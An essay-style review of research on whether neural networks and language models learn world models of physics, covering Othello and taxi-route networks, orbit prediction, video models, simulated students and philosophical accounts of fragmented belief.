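Joshi and colleagues also trained Alpaca, an early chatbot, on true answers to questions that often attract false ones. On unrelated questions from the same collection, its rate of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers lowered the rate to 10%. This suggests that the model had already learned something general about truthful writers. But "no" is often the right answer in that collection, so the model may partly have learned to say no. On a different set of questions about misconceptions, the rate as judged by humans rose only from 54% to 59%, which could be due to chance.

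Physics textbooks probably give a model a consistent Newtonian writer to imitate. It is much less clear that the rest of its training text contains a writer who consistently believes in impetus.

### How later training narrows the mixture

Developers take a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and train it further to answer as a helpful assistant. Kang and colleagues argue that this further training gives the model a single "voice" and makes its apparent personality depend much less on the prompt. They compared seven models before and after such training, using conversations between people and between people and chatbots. The base models gave people's replies about the same probability as their own, while the further-trained models gave their own replies much higher probabilities. Because the conversations were not about physics, the results show that the range of voices narrows,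 but not whether the range of physical beliefs also does.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) treats later training as evidence about the assistant's character. Each example adds weight to the characters who would have given that reply. In the worked example, the Newtonian assistant starts with a weight of 0.7 and the impetus assistant with 0.3. If later training multiplied the odds of the Newtonian assistant by ten, its weight would rise to 0.96, and answers in separate chats would match 92% of the time.

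Under *the persona selection model*, a language model still has a distribution over versions of the assistant, so chance and context affect which one answers. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links the default assistant to a direction in a model's internal activity, and likewise reports that some prompts and conversations can move the model away from it.

A model can contradict itself without appearing to switch between writers. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it answered "no", then immediately said the equation was correct. Marks and colleagues attribute this to a strong bias towards answering "no" to simple arithmetic questions. Their best guess is that the model was combining two views of the assistant, as someone who expects trick questions and as someone knowledgeable. But the bias could explain the reply even if the model was not simulating any characters.

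### Which pattern do repeated answers resemble?

When Tufino and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 each question in 30 separate chats, without reasoning, it usually settled on one answer, right or wrong. If it had instead had a 70% chance of giving the Newtonian answer to every question, all 30 chats would produce that answer only about once in 44,000 tries. Its answers were more evenly divided on only a few questions, including one it got right 43% of the time.

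These results look more like a patchwork than a mixture with fixed weights. The researchers used a temperature of 0.7, which favours more likely words, but when a single word decides the answer, this would only raise a 70% chance to 77%. The data are still a poor test of the hypothesis, because most of the errors came from misread pictures and so don't show whose physics the model was using.

*Educational data augmentation in physics education research using ChatGPT* reports an older experiment that used questions in words. Kieser and colleagues gave the Force Concept Inventory 14 times to a version of ChatGPT based on GPT-4. It answered 19 of the 30 questions correctly every time and one incorrectly every time, while its answers to the other ten varied.

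The total scores also show no sign that ChatGPT switched between whole belief systems, though there were only 14 runs. If ChatGPT answered all 30 questions of a run in one chat, a persistent belief system would concentrate the errors in some runs. For example, if 70% of runs were Newtonian, with no errors, and the other 30% had ten errors each, the total score would have a standard deviation of about 4.6. The actual standard deviation was 1.27, slightly less than the 1.45 expected if errors on different questions were independent.

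### Simulated students

The mixture hypothesis also predicts that a prompt can change the mixture's weights. Kieser and colleagues told ChatGPT to answer as a 10th-grade student in eight runs and as an engineering student in 18. It averaged 24.3 out of 30 in both roles and 24.9 without a role, and the differences were not statistically significant. Naming a kind of student therefore did not bring out the mistakes such students make. Li, Chen and colleagues later got a similar result when they told models to answer as weak students.

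Naming a misconception had a much larger effect, but the results were unrealistic. When ChatGPT simulated someone who thinks that the stronger of two bodies exerts the greater force, it got almost every question wrong, although this belief mainly concerns Newton's third law. When it simulated someone who believes in centrifugal force, it scored as well as usual. When asked to explain its choices for the breaking string, it described what a believer might think and then gave the correct answer. ChatGPT could therefore describe the misconceptions, but these results don't show that it could reason like someone who held them.

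*Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?* (2026) proposes a more precise measure, using 30 misconceptions about Python. The measure counts only the wrong answer that a misconception implies, so other wrong answers don't count as evidence of the misconception.

A model simulating a false belief should also keep it when the criticism is irrelevant. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026), seven models played students who had given a wrong answer in mathematics. The models received relevant advice, received advice about a different misconception, or were told only that the answer was wrong. For a student who adds ½ and ¼ by adding the tops and the bottoms, for example, relevant advice would explain common denominators. On arithmetic problems, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 changed to the correct answer 91% of the time after relevant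 advice, 89% after advice about a different misconception, and 73% when told only that the answer was wrong.

The researchers subtract the average of the last two rates from the first. Llama's score was 0.10, where 1 would mean it changed its answer only after relevant advice. The other models also scored close to zero with ordinary prompts. Do and colleagues conclude that the models drop the role and solve the problem again. Some real students would also correct themselves after hearing only that they were wrong, so a score of 1 is probably too high a standard. Still, the simulated beliefs were too unstable for us to assume that a belief system always persists within a chat.

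Fine-tuning works better than prompting. Training on examples of selective correction raised the score by up to 0.56, and *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) describes much other work on fine-tuning models to predict students' errors. But a model's behavior after this extra training is no longer evidence of what it learned from ordinary training. To test the mixture hypothesis more fairly, researchers could give a base model a passage written by a real student and see whether its continuation reflects that student's beliefs about physics.

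### Three worlds with different physics

In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro the harder task of working out the laws of three worlds from everyday descriptions of events. Newer models have since overtaken these models.

- *The F = mv world.* A push determines an object's speed instead of its acceleration, so the object reaches full speed at once and stops when the push ends. An object released from a moving hand falls straight down, as many people wrongly expect in the real world.
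- *The Aristotelian world.* Heavier things fall faster, smoke rises and stones sink of their own accord, and a cart stops soon after the pushing does. The Sun and stars follow different rules.
- *The decay world.* Every measurable quantity in a closed system shrinks by 1% a second. A weight on a spring that swings 10 centimetres will swing 3.7 centimetres after 100 seconds, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37. Temperature, spin and the size of an orbit shrink at the same rate.

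In each trial, the model inferred rules from 10 or 12 observations, rewrote them so that someone else could apply them, predicted what would happen in new situations, and reviewed its work for errors. Each of these four stages took place in a new conversation that contained only the necessary text from earlier stages. Zhang banned words such as "momentum" and "inertia", even in a sentence denying that they applied. Two language models marked the answers, and a person settled their disagreements.

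Each model had five trials per world. A trial passed only if the first three stages had no failures. In the first two worlds, the rules also had to be well organised.

| Trials passed | F = mv | Aristotelian | Decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| All | 6 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

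In the F = mv world, GPT-5.5 got the physics right in all five trials, but three failed under the strict rule only because its rules were repetitive or poorly organised. Judged on physics alone, nine of the 15 trials passed.

The models still sometimes used Newton's physics. Gemini brought back F = ma in four of its five attempts to infer the rules of the F = mv world, though it then made correct predictions in three of those four. In the Aristotelian world, Claude once described an object as speeding up or slowing down as it fell, which none of the observations supported. Another time, it predicted how a feather would fall in an evacuated chamber, when it should have rejected the vacuum as impossible.

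Zhang also counts some doubtful cases as intrusions. Zhang marked Claude down for writing that it would not assume that a feather falls like an iron ball, although Claude was setting that idea aside, not using it. Gemini predicted that an arrow would drop as soon as it left the bow. Zhang includes this because Gemini had not found an Aristotelian explanation for the arrow's flight, but the prediction is hardly Newtonian and looks more like overuse of the Aristotelian rule that forced motion stops when the push does.

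In the decay world, the models got 37 of 60 numerical predictions right. The other 23 had the right direction but the wrong ratio, typically because the models assumed, as a physicist might, that energy was what decayed. A spring's energy is proportional to the square of its swing, so if energy fell by 1% a second, a 10-centimetre swing would shrink to about 6.1 centimetres in 100 seconds instead of 3.7.

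None of the predictions had the wrong direction, but the direction was easy to predict because everything in that world shrinks. No trial passed, but passing required all four predictions to be right, which would happen only about 14% of the time if each had an independent 62% chance of being right. With only 15 trials, the true pass rate could easily be above 10%.

Few writers, if any, believe that everything decays by 1% a second, so a model could hardly have found the 37 correct answers by choosing among the belief systems in its training text. The mixture equation can account for these answers only if z includes people who can reason from any rules they are given, and then it no longer explains much. The intrusions also do not look like switches to a Newtonian writer, who would have got the direction of many changes wrong as well. The models mostly followed the new rule and used familiar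 physics for part of the calculation.

The models were also poor at finding these errors. In trials with a content error in the first three stages, their reviews reported no error in 5 of 6 cases in the F = mv world, 7 of 9 in the Aristotelian world and 10 of 15 in the decay world. Asking a model to check its work is therefore an unreliable way to tell whether it has mixed two kinds of physics.

### Videos that break familiar laws

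Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *InPhyRe Discovers*, tested whether models could learn altered physical laws from examples. They made computer-generated videos of collisions, some of which were physically impossible. In one set, a moving object hit a stationary one of equal mass and continued at the same speed, when it should have stopped. In another, only red objects could pass through others. A model saw example videos with questions and answers, then had to predict a new collision from its first frame.

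Thirteen open models took the test. Without examples, they scored above 80% on ordinary collisions in only 6 of 39 model-scenario combinations, even though some could state the relevant law. Three examples helped a great deal, raising the average score of one model, Qwen2-VL, from 49% to 98%. When the examples broke familiar laws, most models did worse than on the corresponding ordinary collisions.

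Five GPT and Gemini models were just as uneven when given two examples. Gemini 2 Flash scored 92% on ordinary collisions and 71% when the moving object kept its speed, but only 11% when red objects could pass through others. Newer models may do better.

The mixture equation could explain why examples of impossible events help less. Suppose a model gives a familiar law a weight of 0.999 and an altered law a weight of 0.001, and each example is ten times more likely under the altered law. Three examples would make the two laws only about equally likely.

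But the open models may not have learned much about the laws from the videos. When Sreekumar and Boddeti replaced the example videos with frames from unrelated ones and kept the questions and answers, accuracy changed by less than a percentage point in 87% of combinations. When they kept the videos and removed the questions and answers, almost every model did much worse. Many of the correct predictions about impossible collisions therefore probably came from the pattern of the written answers.

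## Do trained networks learn a physical model, part of one, or none?

Several explanations often fit a system's answers: a correct model applied with noise, one wrong theory, a fragmented model, or no model. Researchers can narrow these down by examining a network's internal activity or by retraining it. Most have used small networks trained on one narrow domain, such as a board game or a street map, because they know exactly what a correct model of it would contain.

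### Probing, intervening and retraining

Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, the layer's activity. Researchers can train a probe to read some quantity from this list. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. If this probe can read a ball's direction in situations it wasn't trained on, the activity contains that direction in an easily usable form.

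Some of what a probe finds may come straight from the input, so researchers compare the result with one from an untrained network. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used a probe to identify a taxi's location from the turns it had taken. The probe was right 10% of the time in an untrained network and more than 90% of the time in trained ones. A trained network may still contain the information without using it.

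An intervention tests whether the network uses the information that a probe decodes. Researchers alter the network's activity so that the probe gives a different reading, then check whether the network's output changes to match. With a linear probe, they can do this by adding a multiple of the probe's weights to the activity. If turning the encoded direction of a ball by 30 degrees also turns the predicted path by 30 degrees, the network uses that representation to predict the path.

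In a retraining test, researchers train an already trained network on a few examples of a new task and see how it generalises from them. For example, a network that already represents a ball's speed v should need few examples to learn the ball's kinetic energy, ½mv². Failure is harder to interpret than success, because retraining changes the network and may not use everything it had learned.

### The board inside an Othello network

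In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A legal move traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a network on lists of moves without showing it a board or telling it the rules. The network learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly. A probe could read the state of the board from the network's activity, and when the researchers altered that activity to encode a different board, the predicted moves changed to match that board.

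Early linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong when classifying each as black, white or empty, according to Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained probes to identify whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and these were more than 99% accurate from the fourth layer on. The earlier probes had failed because the network did not sort discs by colour. DiSessa's team similarly warned that people's ideas can look disordered to someone who groups situations as a physicist does. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found that a linear probe works even on an Othello network with a single layer.

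The interventions are strong evidence that this network has a model of the board, but it seems to work the board out piecemeal. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 report on the forum LessWrong, describes many rules that each cover a small part of the board. One is roughly "if the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 belong to the opponent". This rule is wrong in some positions, and later layers then correct the mistake. Other parts of the network respond to how many moves the players have made, which is a useful clue because corner squares are rarely legal early in a game.

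Singh and colleagues found that short logical rules described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer well. They switched off the neurons that detect a given pattern of discs. On squares away from the centre, the probability of the move that the pattern made legal fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases. When a different pattern made the same move legal, this happened in only 0.8% of cases. The rules therefore affect what the network does, but it must also have other ways of finding legal moves, because the probability usually did not fall that far.

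Commenters on the LessWrong report question whether many local rules differ from an algorithm. One points out that an ordinary program for checking legal moves also runs a long series of local checks. Another notes that updating the board one move at a time can take up to 60 steps, while the network has only eight layers. Applying rules that are usually right to many squares at once may be close to the best the network can do.

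The Othello network's local rules conflict, like the parts of a fragmented world model, but later layers resolve most of the conflicts into a single board, which the network then uses. This is closer to a correct model applied with a little noise, even though the network computes it from fragments. It is less clear how far the board representation extends beyond the kind of games the network was trained on. Vafa and colleagues tested one Othello network trained on random legal games and another trained on championship games. When they forced unexpected moves, the first still played almost perfectly, but the second failed immediately.

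Evidence from retraining is mixed. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) retrained Othello networks to output the whole board. Even when the board was wrong, it often allowed the same legal moves as the true one, which suggests that the networks had learned little more about the board than they needed to choose moves. But prior training on Othello helped with other questions about the board. After retraining, a network that had learned the game correctly identified which colour had more discs 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from scratch.

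### Two sets of rules in one network

The mixture hypothesis is hard to test in a large language model because nobody can easily measure how much weight the model gives to each belief system. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) avoided this problem by training a small network on two games with conflicting rules. Half of the training games were ordinary Othello, and in the other half a move flipped only the outermost two of the trapped discs. The same opening moves are often legal in both games but lead to different boards.

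A probe trained on one game could be used to alter the network's representation of the board in the other almost as effectively as a probe trained on that second game, so the network did not learn two separate models. A small group of components in the middle layers estimated which game was in progress. When the moves so far fitted both games, the network gave some probability to moves that were legal in only one of them, and 48% of this probability went to moves legal only in ordinary Othello. Changing the activity of those components could raise that share to 68% or lower it to 1%.

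A language model could likewise have one representation of a ball and a tube, and switch between Newton's rule and an impetus rule to predict what happens next. The experiment shows only that a network can learn such an arrangement. Its network was small and was trained on equal amounts of each game, whereas a language model is trained on very unequal amounts of text from many writers.

Another network learned ordinary Othello and a much less similar game, in which trapped discs disappear. It predicted moves in typical examples of the second game almost perfectly. Few move lists fit both games for long, but in those that did, probes read the ordinary board with about 99% accuracy and the second game's board with only 67%. The network had a good model of the second game that broke down in situations that almost never occurred in training, as a fragmented model should.

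### The taxi network and its map

Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained networks on taxi routes through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route gave a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "south-west". The training data included no map, but almost all the turns the networks predicted were legal. A network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route between new pairs of places 97% of the time.

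Making legal moves is a weak test of whether a system has a world model. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that hold 1,000 discs each. A program that picks columns at random will make a legal move more than 99% of the time without representing anything about the board.

They therefore used a stricter test. Two routes that reach the same intersection, with the same destination, should allow the same continuations. A network trained on random routes passed about half the time, and the one trained on shortest routes about a tenth of the time. The researchers also tried to reconstruct the map from the random-route network's directions. It had streets with impossible orientations, such as one labelled north-west that ran east, and flyovers above other streets. Random errors did not seem to explain this, because a map reconstructed from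 real routes with errors added at the same rate was much closer to Manhattan. They concluded that the network was very far from recovering the true map.

Detours also made the shortest-route network fail more often. When each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced by the legal turn the network rated least likely, the share of valid rides fell from 99% to 66%. The network's training routes averaged about 40 turns, and about a third of rides that long would include at least one detour, so a single detour was probably enough to ruin most of the rides that included one.

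*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, September 2026) reached a very different conclusion about the random-route network, finding an accurate map in its internal activity. The researchers could read the taxi's location from this activity with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections. When they changed the encoded location to a different intersection next to the destination, the network chose the correct turn from the new location in 93% of 200 cases. It never chose that turn without the change, and chose it in only 8% of cases when they inserted a random intersection instead. The network also encoded which intersection each street leads to and the direction of the destination.

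According to Beckmann and colleagues, the network makes errors because it loses track of the taxi's location on this map. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activity. The signal for the taxi's true location weakens when a long ride is still far from its destination, a situation that is rare in the training data. The pattern for another intersection can then become stronger, and the network may choose a turn that is legal there but not at the taxi's true location. Many of these mix-ups are harmless, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns.

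The researchers also repeated the test with two routes to the same place. A probe read the correct shared location in all 146 pairs they inspected, including 94 that failed the test. Strengthening the signal for the true location raised the share of rides with no illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%. The slips may also explain why random errors did not reproduce the strange map, since a network that is tracking the wrong location can make several related mistakes in a row.

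This network therefore appears to have a correct model and to apply it with noise, although strengthening the signal did not remove all the errors. This conclusion does not extend to the network trained on shortest routes. The first three rows of the table come from Vafa and colleagues, and the rest come from Beckmann and colleagues.

| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
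| Next turn is legal | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Same continuations after two routes to one place | 10% | 50% |
| Valid rides when three-quarters of turns are random detours | 0% | 74% |
| Intersections readable with at least 90% accuracy | 12.7% | 99.6% |
| Streets readable by a probe | 23.5% | 89.2% |
| Typical error when researchers steer it in a chosen direction | 26° | 18° |

The shortest-route network learned usable information about direction but much less of the map, so it is a better example of a partial model. How much of the map it learned is unclear, because Vafa and colleagues' own probe identified its location correctly 91% of the time, averaged over rides. Checking only whether turns were legal would not have distinguished the two networks.

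Later designs lose track of their position less often. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) used a narrower network with the same number of layers as the random-route one, and also trained it to predict its own next internal state. Beckmann and colleagues found that a network of this kind made this error about a sixth as often as the original.

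### Orbits without forces

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained these paths with a gravitational force, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues studied whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns about this force.

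Researchers trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the positions of planets in new systems almost perfectly. They then retrained it to predict forces, giving it the true force at 1% of the positions in our own solar system, but it predicted the forces at the other positions poorly. A simple method that started from the planets' true positions, velocities and masses did well with the same examples.

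Vafa and colleagues also retrained the network to predict the strength of the force in thousands of systems, then used software to search for a formula that matched its predictions. Five samples of predictions gave five different formulas, and none was Newton's. One of them, cos(cos(2.19m₁)), does not involve distance. They conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample.

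The network's force predictions clearly did not follow Newton's law, but the evidence that it used five different laws is weaker. All five samples were drawn at random from one retrained network's predictions, so they had no systematic differences that could have triggered different laws. If the predictions followed no simple formula, the software could easily have found a different bad fit each time. A fragmented model should give different laws for recognisably different situations, such as near and distant planets.

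The study is better evidence that the network models paths but not forces. On Andreas's scale, the network resembles an orrery more than a simulator with gravity. A person who can catch a ball but draws the wrong forces on a tossed coin has a similar gap. The retraining test does not rule out that the network represented something like a force that retraining failed to use.

The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* objects to the study calling this network a "foundation model". The network was about 10,000 times smaller than the largest language models. Vafa says in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* that the team was asking whether AI had so far made the leap from prediction to world models, not whether it could.

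The team also ran a small test on three large language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun, along with the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The prompt did not say that the values were forces. Most predictions were poor, although the task is easy for anyone who thinks of gravity. With one planet and one sun, the force times the square of the distance is always the same, so a single value is enough to work out the others. The models could surely state Newton's law, so they probably failed to recognise that it applied. Much stronger models have since replaced them.

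The orbit network's small size was probably not its main problem either. It received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so when training began, its representations of neighbouring positions were no more alike than those of distant ones. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, probed the original network and found only a rough map of space, with an R² of 0.86, where 1 would be perfect. Without accurate distances, the network could hardly compute a force that depends on distance.

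Liu and colleagues trained new networks on exact coordinates and added small errors to the training inputs, which taught the networks to recover from their own mistakes. What the networks learned depended on how many past positions they could use. With 100 positions, a probe could read the size and shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, it could read the force almost perfectly (0.999) but the ellipse less well (about 0.9).

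Newton's laws explain why two positions are enough. If a planet's acceleration is a and the time between positions is Δt, then approximately:

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + a × Δt²

For example, take a planet at (1, 0) that was at (0.980, −0.199) a moment earlier. In the units used here, its acceleration towards the sun is 1 and Δt is 0.2. Its next horizontal coordinate is 2 − 0.980 − 0.04 = 0.980 and its next vertical coordinate is 0.199, which continues a circle around the sun. A network given only two positions has to account for the acceleration somehow, but a network given 100 can fit an ellipse to them and follow it.

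The same equation makes the probe result less impressive, because it gives the acceleration as a weighted sum of three positions, and a linear probe computes weighted sums. A probe could therefore find the force's direction and size along each axis in any network that held the last two positions and a very accurate prediction of the next. Liu and colleagues did not retrain their networks on forces, and the sun's pull was equally strong in all their simulated systems, so it is still unknown whether the two-position network has a general law of gravity.

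Their results show that a network that fails to find Newton's law may still have found another model. The network with 100 positions appears to describe orbits consistently, in a way closer to Kepler's, and it predicted future positions more accurately than the network that encoded forces. A network trained only to predict is therefore unlikely to learn about forces if ellipses give better predictions.

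### Generated videos and impossible events

Video generators seem a natural place to look for intuitive physics, since they learn to predict what a scene will look like next. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) tests them against footage of 66 physical events, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the way. The models were given the start of each event and generated the next five seconds. Their Physics-IQ score combines four comparisons with the real video, covering where movement occurs, when it occurs, how much there is and how closely the pixels match. A score of 100% means the generated video resembles the real one as closely as a second filming of the same event does.

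The best model scored 29.5%, and models that made more realistic-looking videos did not score higher. The test covered Sora, Runway Gen 3, Pika 1.0 and other models of that period, so the scores are out of date. Comparable scores for the video models of late 2026 are hard to find.

Low scores also have several possible explanations. Some models, including Sora, received only one frame and a written description. A still picture does not show how fast a ball is moving, so even a perfect physical model could put the ball in the wrong place. Suppose the real and generated balls each cross 100 pixels and share 50 of them. The score for location is the shared area divided by the total area the two balls cross, so even a physically possible path would score only 50/150 = 33%. The Physics-IQ results are therefore compatible with all four accounts of what the models learned.

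Other tests adapt the looking-time experiments on infants and do not require the model to put anything into words. Researchers show a model matched videos of possible and impossible events. If the model predicts what comes next, they can measure its "surprise" as the difference between its prediction and what the video shows, which should be larger for the impossible event. V-JEPA, a model from Meta, suits this test because it learns by predicting hidden parts of videos, although it predicts its internal representations of those parts rather than their pixels.

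*Pixels to Principles* (Ballout, Jassim and Bruni, 2025) reports that Garrido and colleagues found that vision models trained on unlabelled video do much better on such tests than multimodal language models, which combine vision with language. This supports the view that the video-trained models have at least a partial model of how objects behave. But surprise alone cannot show whether a network represents a principle, such as that solid objects do not pass through each other, or only detects that a sequence of images is unlike its training videos.

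### Between seeing and answering

To find where multimodal language models go wrong, Ballout and colleagues asked them whether events in GRASP, a set of simulated videos, were plausible. In these videos, for example, a ball either falls or hangs in mid-air. People are right about 80% of the time. The models, which included Qwen 2.5 VL, InternVL 2.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, scored no more than 54%, where guessing would give 50%.

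The averages hide large differences between scenes. InternVL 2.5 was right 97.7% of the time on one type of scene about gravity and support. Half the videos of each type were plausible, so always giving the same answer would have scored only 50%. A fragmented physical model would produce such uneven success, but InternVL 2.5 might also have picked up on a visual clue specific to that type of scene.

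The researchers then trained probes to distinguish plausible from implausible videos, using activity from the vision encoder, which processes the images, and from the language model, which produces the answer. In GRASP, the vision encoder's activity separated the two kinds of video well, but the language model's activity separated them less clearly. Ballout and colleagues conclude that the main problem is a poor connection between vision and language.

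The way a model has to answer can also greatly affect its accuracy. In one test, Qwen 2.5 VL had to identify which of four directions an object was moving in. It was right 99.4% of the time when the researchers took the answer it gave the highest probability, but only 41.7% of the time when it first described the video in its own words. Similarly, Smith and colleagues' students predicted a ball's fall much better when they placed a bucket to catch it than when they drew its path.

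The probe results do not prove that the vision encoder has a model of physics. The probes were trained on labelled examples and tested on the same 16 types of scene. A probe could have learned to label a scene "implausible" when a ball was in a certain part of the picture, even if nothing in the encoder represented the event as impossible. It would help to test the probes on new types of scene, and to alter the encoder's activity to see whether the answer changes.

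The models scored at most 52% on IntPhys 2, a harder set of more realistic videos about whether objects persist, keep their properties, move continuously and stay solid. Probes of both the vision encoder and the language model did no better than chance. This is the strongest evidence here that trained networks lack a physical model. An important weakness is that the main test gave the models only one frame per second, and an object falls 2 metres in 0.64 seconds. If the probes used the same frames, they may sometimes have missed the crucial moment.

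### Pulleys described in code

A pulley system's mechanical advantage is the factor by which it multiplies a pull. If four sections of rope share a load of 100 newtons, each carries 25, so a pull of 25 newtons can hold the load and the mechanical advantage is 4. Psychologists have used such problems to study people's mental models of machines. In *LLM world models are mental*, Robertson and Wolff (2025) gave them to language models as computer code for drawing diagrams. The models had probably not been trained on pulley problems in this form.

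The code includes details that do not affect the answer, so a model has to work out which parts matter. Counting the pulleys is a crude shortcut that often gives a reasonable estimate, because systems with more pulleys tend to have more sections of rope holding the load. But a single pulley fixed to the ceiling only changes the direction of the pull and has a mechanical advantage of 1, while a single pulley that moves with the load has an advantage of 2. A model can distinguish these cases by following the rope, but not by counting pulleys alone.

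Robertson and Wolff describe the models' use of world models as "brittle", which fits a partial model better than a fully reliable one. Their evidence comes from the models' outputs, so it cannot show how the models represent a rope or a load internally. Researchers could probe the models for a representation of the number of rope sections holding the load, then change that representation and see whether the estimated mechanical advantage changes with it.

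## What evidence would show a fragmented world model and not an absent one?

A language model that solves some pulley problems and fails others might have a partial model of pulleys, or it might only count the pulleys. Calling such a system "fragmented" explains nothing unless some pattern of answers would show that the label is wrong. A formal definition of a world model rules out some such shortcuts. Philosophers have also explained how a person can act sensibly on contradictory beliefs, and how that differs from having no beliefs on the subject.

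### The formal criterion

Li and colleagues treat a network as a calculation in two steps. The first, f₁, turns an input into the activity of some middle layer, and the second, f₂, turns that activity into an output. The input comes from a world through an observation function α, such as a camera or a person writing a description. The layer contains a world model if, for every state w of the world,

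g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

Here φ reduces the world to the few facts the model keeps, and g reads those facts from the layer's activity. For the ball in the tube, w is the real ball and tube, α produces a written question about them, φ(w) is the direction the ball takes as it leaves the tube, and g is a probe. The probe's output must match the direction the real ball takes. Both φ and g must be simple, because a complicated enough g could work out the answer by itself.

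The equation still admits some trivial cases, so Li and colleagues add conditions. A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function can read the same facts from the input. It is *emergent* only if no simple function can read them from the output, because a network must represent any fact that its task requires it to output.

Suppose each question describes a ball heading north or south into a tube that turns it 90 degrees left or right. If the question also says that the ball leaves heading east, a probe that finds "east" in the network may have found only a word from the question. If the question doesn't give the exit direction, the network has to combine the entry direction with the turn. A right turn from north or a left turn from south sends the ball east, and the other two combinations send it west.

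No linear probe on the words alone can tell these cases apart. It would have to give high totals to north plus right and south plus left, and low totals to north plus left and south plus right. But the two high totals would add up the same four weights as the two low ones, so their sums would have to be equal. If a linear probe succeeds on the network's activity, it is using something the network computed.

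The *learned* condition excludes more than it seems to. Counts of which words appear near each other already contain a rough linear model of some social and geographical facts, so Li and colleagues think more work is needed to show that language models learned the world maps other researchers have found inside them. Physical measurements raise the same difficulty. A theorem by Floris Takens shows that 2n + 1 successive readings of one quantity are generally enough to reconstruct a system with n variables. A frictionless pendulum has two variables, angle and speed, so five readings of the angle should be enough. A probe that finds the speed in a network given those readings may have found information that was already in the input.

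A world model is *causal* if changing it changes some aspect of the output in the expected way. Li and colleagues give the example of a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. The activity of one neuron showed whether the reviewer felt positive or negative. When the researchers fixed that neuron at zero, the network generated negative text, and when they fixed it at one, the text was positive. The neuron controlled the sentiment of the text without determining each character.

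When a network has only a fragment of a world model, the equation holds in only some states of the world. But a network could represent every ball's direction correctly and then apply one rule to balls on strings and another to balls in tubes. Its physics would be fragmented even though the equation held everywhere, so researchers also have to examine its predictions.

Networks rarely satisfy an equation exactly. Li and colleagues accept a good approximation, but only as evidence of a world model that partly explains what the system does. Heuristics may explain the rest of its behavior, as seems to happen in the Othello network. Suppose that altering the ball's encoded direction changes the answer as expected in 80% of questions. If most of the exceptions involve coiled tubes, a different fragment may be producing those answers. If the exceptions have nothing in common, noise or miscellaneous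 heuristics are more likely.

### How one person can hold conflicting beliefs

The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), Lewis explains that his beliefs were divided into overlapping fragments, which were active in different situations. One fragment included the street's direction, another included the railway's, and both included the belief that the two were parallel. Each fragment was consistent. Lewis did not draw conclusions from the fragments together, and when he finally combined them, he changed his mind and decided that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast–southwest.

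Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, imagines Lewis pointing across the street when asked on Nassau Street to point north, but along the track when asked on the train. Egan argues that a single contradictory belief about Princeton cannot explain this. Someone with such a belief might choose directions at random or give up, though it is hard to say. Lewis does neither, because each map he uses is consistent. Egan compares Lewis's beliefs to an atlas, from which he picks different pages in different places.

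On this account, a fragmented system's contradictory answers should divide into two or more consistent patterns. If they don't, the comparison with Lewis doesn't support calling the system fragmented.

The situation alone does not always determine which set of beliefs someone uses. Egan borrows an example from Robert Stalnaker of a chess player who plays expertly while giving his classmates terrible advice about their own games. In the same situation, he uses one set of beliefs to choose his own moves and another to advise. Similarly, the students could place a bucket under a falling ball but could not draw its path. A test for fragments therefore has to vary the kind of response as well as the question.

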